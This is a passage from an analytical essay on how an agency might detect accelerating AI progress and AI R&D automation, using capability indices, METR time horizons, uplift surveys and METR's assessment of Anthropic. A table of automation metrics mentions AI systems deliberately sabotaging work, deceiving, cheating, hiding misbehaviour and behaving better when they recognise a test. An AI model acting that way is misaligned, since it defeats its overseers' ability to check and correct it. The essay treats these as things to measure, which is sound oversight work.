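If the index rises in a straight line, task length grows exponentially when every doubling takes the same number of points, and superexponentially when each doubling takes fewer points than the last. From o1 to GPT-5, a doubling took 28% fewer points than before. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to about five, even if the index kept rising at the same rate. But many of these scores are uncertain by several points, and the number of points per doubling rose before it fell. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5, with a horizon of about five hours.

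Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem within METR's tasks. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. Their corrected horizons differ most from METR's for models between two and 15 minutes.

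Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. Showing that progress is accelerating requires a scale on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability provides such a scale.

This seems logically right, but some comparisons don't depend on the scale, such as how long different companies take to climb between the same two levels. OpenAI took just under eight months to get from 142.3 to 150.0 on the ECI, and Anthropic, starting two months later, took nine months to cover almost the same range. No rescaling could turn that into an acceleration. This method only compares companies, though, and the leading company is always climbing to levels nobody has reached before, so there is no earlier climb to compare with its own.

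An agency can also choose its scale based on the consequence it worries about. If it worries about AI systems taking over longer research projects, it should convert index scores into task length before looking for a bend in the curve.

### Anthropic's index in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public, and published its own version of the ECI, based partly on internal benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had risen along a straight line, but Mythos Preview scored well above that line. Anthropic used breakpoint regression to estimate how much progress had sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the results for two possible breakpoints.

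| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubled the estimate. The earlier slope hardly changed because it was based on many models, but the later slope was based on very few. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depended mostly on the gap between that model and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later.

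Because the gap is so short, the estimated rate also depends heavily on the announcement date. The essay reads the two scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161. Eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year, three times the old rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model and score a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year, only twice the old one.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This is not decisive, since Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new and larger class of models, but an analyst who waited for the Opus 4.7 result would have been much less confident in a speedup of 4.28. The essay concludes that the jump was probably an outlier. It also calculates that a time horizon starting at 87 hours and doubling every month would pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, though it does not consider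 this case likely. In November, METR published a time horizon of a work week, or roughly 40 hours, for a later OpenAI model.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. On an ordinary test, this looks like a slowdown. Top scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, have stayed between 88% and 93% since 2024. Lee notes that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so models have little left to gain.

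For the time horizon, saturation instead widens the range of plausible values, because METR can't put an upper limit on a model's ability without tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have moved the result to 8 or 20 hours. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which changes the trend as well as the levels.

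On a logarithmic scale, the range for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.64, which is larger than the error in the noisiest case of the earlier table of detection delays. With monthly readings this noisy, it would take more than nine months to have an even chance of detecting the doubling of the growth rate in the table's example.

This is probably too pessimistic, because some of the error affects all models alike and doesn't change the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

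The ECI avoids saturation for longer because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks, but its formula can't handle perfect scores. With a equal to 1, the formula above places a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty for a score of 99%, 6.9 units above for 99.9%, and infinitely far above for 100%. Anyone calculating the index therefore has to replace 100% with another number, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the results. Perfect and near-perfect scores are no longer rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

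Harder tests are expensive. METR pays its engineers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take weeks off to do it. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but their human completion times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not be the same for longer tasks. METR evidently recognizes the measurement problem, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

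### Training towards the test

Developers can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a student to the SAT. The usual sign is that a model does much better on well-known tests than on new or unusual ones. WeirdML may be one of these unusual tests, since it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions.

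Scores can also mislead, though less seriously, without any cheating. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a model can learn from huge numbers of its own attempts. Models really have improved at those subjects, but their scores may be a poor guide to how well they do work that is harder to check.

A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. The software score may matter more than the overall score for a feedback loop in AI research.

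An agency can protect itself by keeping some tasks secret, replacing them regularly and tracking the gap between scores on secret and public tasks. It should also check the tests themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

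Both series date models by their release, but developers use new systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside seeing it. Public testing adds a further delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, but it omits some and does not always add the others promptly after release.

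A constant delay in publication hides more progress as growth speeds up, as with late epidemic reports. In the worked example, if outsiders see everything three months late, the published level is half the true level when the pace has doubled. If developers also start waiting longer to release models, the public series can flatten while progress inside the companies accelerates.

Outsiders can't detect from scores alone that a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. They may notice releases that jump far above the trend, or companies that describe internal results no public model can match. A log of when each model finishes training and enters internal use would let analysts plot ability against those dates. The same log is already needed to measure reporting delays.

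### Scores that do not carry over to work

Epoch AI tested whether the models at the top of its index could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the trial in November with newer models. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for an employee.

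Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria can still save someone a lot of time. But the same gap appears in programming, where automated scoring ought to work best. Software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, usually because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. If that rate holds, a score of 80% means that maintainers would accept the solutions to roughly 40% of the problems.

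Naam found that 80%-success horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

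If the gap between test scores and real work stays constant, the trend is unchanged. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a gap of a factor of 30 means that real work lags by about 18 months. A changing gap is more dangerous because it makes test scores a less reliable warning. If the gap widens, an alarm based on test scores will come too early. If developers find a way to train models for judgement, the gap could close quickly, and real work would speed up without a matching acceleration in test scores. An agency should therefore repeat a small trial like Epoch AI's every few months and publish the ratio between performance on tests and performance on real work.

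### Why many researchers still rely on these measures

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledges that METR's tasks are nearly saturated and does not take the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 literally. Cotra, who works at METR, still thinks its software benchmarks are among the hardest and best available, and that expressing results in human time is the most useful way to make them intuitive. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. A few weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 made that forecast look much too cautious. By November, the horizon had already reached roughly 40 hours.

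The AI Futures Project called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize the measure, do not dispute the exponential trend, and they find that the time humans take predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. When they plotted an abstract ability score instead of task length, the points almost coincided with METR's. The chart may therefore be a fairly good measure of software ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

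These replies mostly defend the trend, while the strongest criticisms concern the levels and how far the results apply outside software, so both can be right. The trend matters more for detecting acceleration, so an agency has good reason to use the two series, provided it doesn't tell ministers that AI can now do a week's work in any job.

### What a capability measure can warn of

AI systems must be able to do a kind of work before a company can hand it over to them, so a capability measure can act as a leading indicator of AI R&D automation. If the time horizon is 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a work month of 160 hours in about June 2027 and a work year of 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028. An agency could publish such dates in advance and treat it as a warning if the time horizon reaches those lengths sooner.

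A single reading is unlikely to show whether the pace has doubled. Three months after the November figure, the horizon would be 71 hours at the current pace and 127 hours if the pace had doubled. A reading with the error typical for Opus 4.6 can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.9, which is more than the ratio between those two figures. Several releases in a row that beat the forecast would be much stronger evidence.

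Neither series shows why progress has sped up. Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview to human research and said AI had not helped significantly, but it kept most of the evidence private. Increased spending could also be a cause. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing fourfold a year. Only a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, would be likely to produce further acceleration by itself. To recognise one, evaluators need evidence from inside the companies, such as METR had for its November assessment of Anthropic.

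## Tracking how far AI speeds up AI research

AI R&D automation drives the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, so measuring it is as close as an agency can get to measuring the cause. Automation should also rise before the pace of progress does, but it is uncertain how much automation is needed for progress to accelerate by itself.

### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, are how strongly progress responds to extra research labour divided by how quickly ideas become harder to find. The worked path is based on a model from Chan and colleagues, in which r is 1.40/1.01, or about 1.39.

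In that model, the growth rate of software is proportional to L^1.40 / A^1.01, where L is research labour and A is software quality. When A doubles, L has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep the growth rate the same. With an r of 1.39, a company needs 65% more research labour after each doubling. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software quality also doubles research labour, so progress speeds up. The same happens for any r above 1.

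Labour grows less than this while people still do part of the work. Suppose AI does a share s of the research, and total labour equals human labour to the power 1 − s times AI labour to the power s (a Cobb-Douglas formula). With a fixed number of people, each doubling of A multiplies total labour by 2^s, so progress accelerates by itself only if s is above 1/r.

| r | Labour needed to keep the pace after software doubles | Share of research AI must do before progress accelerates by itself |
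|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.66 times | Never accelerates |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | Never accelerates |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 83% |
| 1.39 | 1.65 times | 72% |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 53% |
| 3.2 | 1.24 times | 31% |

The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and their 90% ranges run from 0.4 to 3.2. An agency that tracked only the share of research that is automated therefore could not tell whether acceleration would become self-sustaining at 31%, at 83% or never. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close to it.

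### What could hold the feedback back

The estimates of r allow for diminishing returns, but several other obstacles could stop the feedback even if r is above 1.

Computing power may be the most serious bottleneck. A leading developer employs thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that its chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's AI. These AI researchers would have to share the chips with the experiments that test their ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, although researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases.

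Data could also run short, because the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts because a program can check the results. Much of AI research offers similarly quick feedback, but biology often does not. Acceleration could therefore occur inside AI companies but spread slowly to other fields.

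Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster and everything else has to wait for it, research can speed up at most tenfold, however good AI becomes at the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate. There is also no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as long training runs, would limit progress.

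An agency could learn more about all of these obstacles by asking companies how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Estimating r properly requires the same figures.

### Fourteen ways to measure automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, proposes 14 metrics, in four groups, that companies and outsiders could track. The last column of the table gives one or two ways each could mislead.

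| Group | Metric | What it measures | Who can collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Companies, outside evaluators | Mostly covers software; answers leak into training data |
| Experiments | People and AI compared | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies, outside evaluators | Depends on the people and tasks chosen |
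| Experiments | Oversight tests | Share of deliberate AI sabotage that a company's checks catch | Companies | Test environments are unrealistic |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | Tendency of AI systems to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies, outside evaluators | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| Experiments | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers | Large changes in pace can look small |
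| Surveys | Staff views | Reported use of AI and gains from it | Companies | People overestimate their gains |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research priorities, training runs and releases | Companies, reporting in confidence | Staff may not notice how far they rely on AI advice |
| Operations | Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Companies | Changed priorities look like automation |
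| Operations | Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, by level of review | Companies | Faults that nobody finds do not count |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Companies, reporting in confidence | Better detection raises the count |
| Organisation | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; outsiders from public sources | Hiring can hide automation |
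| Organisation | Use of computing power | Its division among research activities | Companies; outsiders by estimate | More efficient models need less power for the same work |
| Organisation | Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies | Rises when chips get more expensive |
| Organisation | Permissions | Actions AI may take without human approval | Companies | Staff may approve requests without reading them |

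Tests of AI on research tasks can give the earliest warning, because they show what AI could do before a company lets it. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that rising scores show that automation is getting closer, not how far away it is. Comparing AI with people would show more about how far away it is, but paying skilled participants makes this much more expensive.

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the pace itself, but the proposed unit, a yearly percentage reduction, makes acceleration hard to see. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the computing power needed for a given score falls by 84% in a year. If that pace doubles, the yearly reduction rises only to 97.5%. The doubling time would show the same change more clearly, as a drop from 4.5 months to 2.25.

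The organisational metrics are fairly easy to collect, since companies already keep most of the records, but they are ambiguous. A falling headcount would suggest automation, yet a company whose researchers have become more productive may want more of them. Several measures that move together are better evidence. For example, if researchers spend fewer hours on coding while the company runs more AI internally and finishes more experiments per person, automation is a more likely explanation than a change of priorities.

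The tests of oversight and misalignment, and the counts of defects and subversion incidents, mainly concern whether people can still control the research. They would not detect acceleration, but they could affect how urgently a government should respond to it, for instance if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more faults.

### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes the most specific figure, the proportion of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

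OpenAI reports that nearly all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents that can run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google describes similarly wide use. These statements describe how widely AI is used but don't measure how much of the work it does, so OpenAI could make the same statement after full automation.

Anthropic's figure was only 26% in August, so it has more room to rise than a share of code already above 80%, which makes it a better indicator. But with only two readings, the projected dates depend heavily on the curve chosen. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% that November. A logistic curve through the same readings reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. A reading in October would help show which curve fits better, since the straight line gives 36% for that month and the logistic curve 59%. *AI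 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that is close to the straight line, with near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

The number also depends on what Anthropic counts as R&D work and as high-level supervision. If a company splits its projects into smaller pieces, AI may complete more pieces alone without doing more of the research.

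### Surveys, trials and logs

The share of work that AI does differs from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds people up. AI might write most of a company's code but save little time if people have to check every line.

The easiest way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to ask the people doing it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. If AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, the speed gain is large, but the gain in value may be small because the researcher might not have built the dashboard without AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

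Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research on overestimation. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

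Anthropic's surveys have had similar problems. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In another company survey, in March 2026, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as valuable to the company as having every employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain this large was very unlikely.

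Controlled trials don't rely on people's impressions. METR randomly assigned software tasks to be done with or without AI and compared how long they took. In early 2025, AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) reported in a February update that tasks took 18% less time with AI for some of the same developers and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result ruled out a slowdown.

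These later figures are probably too low. Some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so the tasks on which it helped most tended to drop out of the trial. The problem gets worse as AI improves, and trials also become more expensive because tasks done without AI take much longer than those done with it. An agency therefore cannot count on trials when it would need them most.

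Task logs record what people produce and are easy to update. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding tools took hold, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimates the real gain in a note published by METR, though some METR staff disagree with the note. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, an eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

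This estimate barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers must have become about 23 times as fast at coding while spending 17% of their time on it. If it substitutes well, they became 4.8 times as fast but now spend 83% of their time coding. The estimated uplift is 2.75 in one case and 2.91 in the other.

The estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. AI may write longer code for the same function, and people now ask for programs they hardly need. Kwa's rough guess, from an early trial, is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long. If that is right, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to around 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

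| Method | Group and date | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Open-source developers, early 2025 | 0.84 |
| Trial | Some of the same developers, late 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Trial | New recruits, late 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Survey, value | Technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Survey, speed | Technical workers, early 2026 | 3 |
| Survey, output | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 |
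| Code logs | Anthropic contributors, spring 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Informal poll, speed | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 |

The trial figures are speeds calculated from the time taken. The table shows why an agency shouldn't plot figures from different methods on one chart and call the result a trend. Even Anthropic's own figures of 4 and 12 came from polls that were run differently. Because the table mixes different people, tools and dates, it does not show that one method gives higher figures than another by a fixed amount.

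A biased survey can still reveal a change if the bias stays the same. An agency could ask the same people the same question about value every quarter. METR recommends also asking managers, who may judge the gains more soberly. Code logs would provide data between surveys, and a small trial on randomly chosen tasks would provide an occasional check while people are still willing to take part.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

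If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than ten times. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research equals labour uplift (how many times faster AI makes researchers) to the power 0.55, times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 raises the pace by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

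Cotra arrives at a much higher requirement, about ten, partly because the target is different. Cotra asks what would double progress in AI capabilities, which also depend on how much computing power goes into training. The calculation has three steps:

1. Researchers improve only the software. If software normally accounts for half of all progress and training compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
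2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift has to be the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the doubled pace therefore takes more and more uplift, and after several months the requirement may be about ten.

The table applies the first two steps, with software providing half of normal progress.

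| Labour uplift | Pace of software progress | Pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

A labour uplift of four would thus be a dramatic change inside a company, but capability scores would rise only 50% faster than normal. This is the best argument for tracking uplift despite the poor data. It also means that by the time the overall pace has doubled, AI is probably already doing much of the research.

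Cotra notes that the requirement of ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speedup in Anthropic's October poll. The match only weakly supports either number. If software provides two-thirds of normal progress instead of half, the second step gives 6.25 instead of 9. The poll was also informal, with staff voting by emoji on Slack.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of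 its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR got more than it had expected, including scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models itself.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated models by when they became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could include unreleased models and avoid the delay between internal use and public release.

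| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

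METR offers two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration never happened, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz writes that the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. METR's overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and most but not all of the team agreed with it.

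METR then tried to work out what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

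If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The lower and upper ends of the interval give 1.4 and 2.4 times. The 80% is also a very uncertain guess, so the true range is wider.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and which findings depended on it. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

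Even with these limits, the assessment is much better evidence than a company's statement about itself. METR saw data no outsider had seen before, it had no financial reason to exaggerate, and its conclusion went against its expectations. The assessment's weakness as a warning system is that other outsiders can't repeat the analysis, and a second assessment would need Anthropic's permission.

### From the break to publication

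The faster trend began in October 2025 and METR published its estimate in November 2026, a delay of 12 to 13 months. Other evidence came out in between.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic says AI's effect is well short of doubling its pace |
| August 2026 | Anthropic says AI speeds up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| Late September 2026 | Anthropic estimates a speedup of at least 1.5 |
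| Early November 2026 | Anthropic says it may imminently reach its acceleration threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | METR estimates about twice the earlier pace |

Some of the delay was unavoidable. Before the break, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year. If a new model had arrived every month, and each score had a typical error of three points, the formula for detection delay gives an even chance of confirming a 1.9-fold pace after about seven months, which would have been May 2026. METR began its work in August, finished eleven weeks later, and published a week after that. Most of the avoidable delay therefore came before anyone outside had access.

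On the worked path, the pace rises from double to tenfold in only 7.6 months, so a one-year delay in detection would have outlasted the whole period for a response. Anthropic is not on that path, because AI has not automated all of its research. Also, if hiring and other ordinary causes started the acceleration in 2025, the part that matters for feedback began later, and the delay in detecting it was shorter. METR gives no date for when AI became the main cause.

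### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met under two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

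Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, since progress has roughly doubled and AI is probably the main reason it is still this fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup in AI research below a factor of two, with less confidence than before because the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". By early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share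 sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but replied that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

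The disagreement depends partly on how the conditions are read. If AI has to account for the entire doubling, the central estimate of about 1.7 falls short. If progress only has to have doubled with AI as the main cause, 1.9 is close enough to the threshold that measurement error could put the true figure on either side. The word "expect" favours Cotra, since a company that forecasts a doubled pace meets the first condition before it reaches that pace. The baselines also differ, because the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the present with a period that included Anthropic's slow stretch.

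METR's interval, taken at face value, implies a roughly 40% chance that the pace exceeds 2. Under the cost-loss rule, any precaution that costs less than 40% of the loss it would prevent is therefore worth taking, whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. A single threshold at 2 encourages long arguments about a difference that nobody can measure. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has crossed the threshold, and it has commercial reasons both to advertise fast progress and to avoid the obligations that may follow.

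### What would count against compounding

METR's assessment is much better evidence for a doubled pace of AI research than for a pace that keeps rising, so an agency should decide now which observations would show that the speedup isn't growing.

The most informative result would be rising automation with no change in the pace of progress. Suppose the share of work that Anthropic's AI completes with only high-level supervision goes from 26% to 60%, while capability scores keep rising at 1.9 times their old rate. The extra AI labour would then not be increasing the pace, presumably because ideas were getting harder to find or a shortage of chips was delaying experiments. Cotra's third step implies that uplift must increase somewhat just to maintain the doubled pace, so this outcome is quite possible.

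It will take a while to tell from the scores whether the AI-driven speedup is constant or compounding. If it stays at 1.7 from November 2026 to May 2027, Anthropic's index should rise by about 13 points. If it instead compounds to about 3.5, as in the extrapolation from the AI Futures Project's figures, the index should rise by about 19. That difference of five or six points is not much larger than the error in a single score, but scores from three or four new models should be enough to detect it.

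A return towards the old trend would count more strongly against compounding. If Mythos Preview jumped ahead because of its size, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests, progress would slow again once computing power returned to its usual growth. The later internal models make this less likely.

Continued acceleration would not prove compounding either. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which by itself increases the effective input to research about 1.6-fold. An agency should therefore subtract the contribution of extra chips before it attributes a faster pace to AI labour.

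Code output is weak evidence of a slowdown. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. It more than doubled in one quarter, then rose by 38% in the next. But the last figure covers only about half of its quarter, and people may have less use for more code.

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR examined experiments and chips. An agency with legal access should ask each company every quarter how long a typical experiment waits for computing power and how many experiments it takes to find an improvement of a given size. If AI labour keeps growing and both figures rise, the feedback is probably weakening.

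## Looking for the transition in economic data

AI companies control most of the evidence about how fast AI research is moving, but governments publish figures on output, wages, investment and energy that anyone can check. If AI transforms the economy, these figures must eventually change, but economists disagree about which will change first and whether any will change early enough to give warning.

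### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

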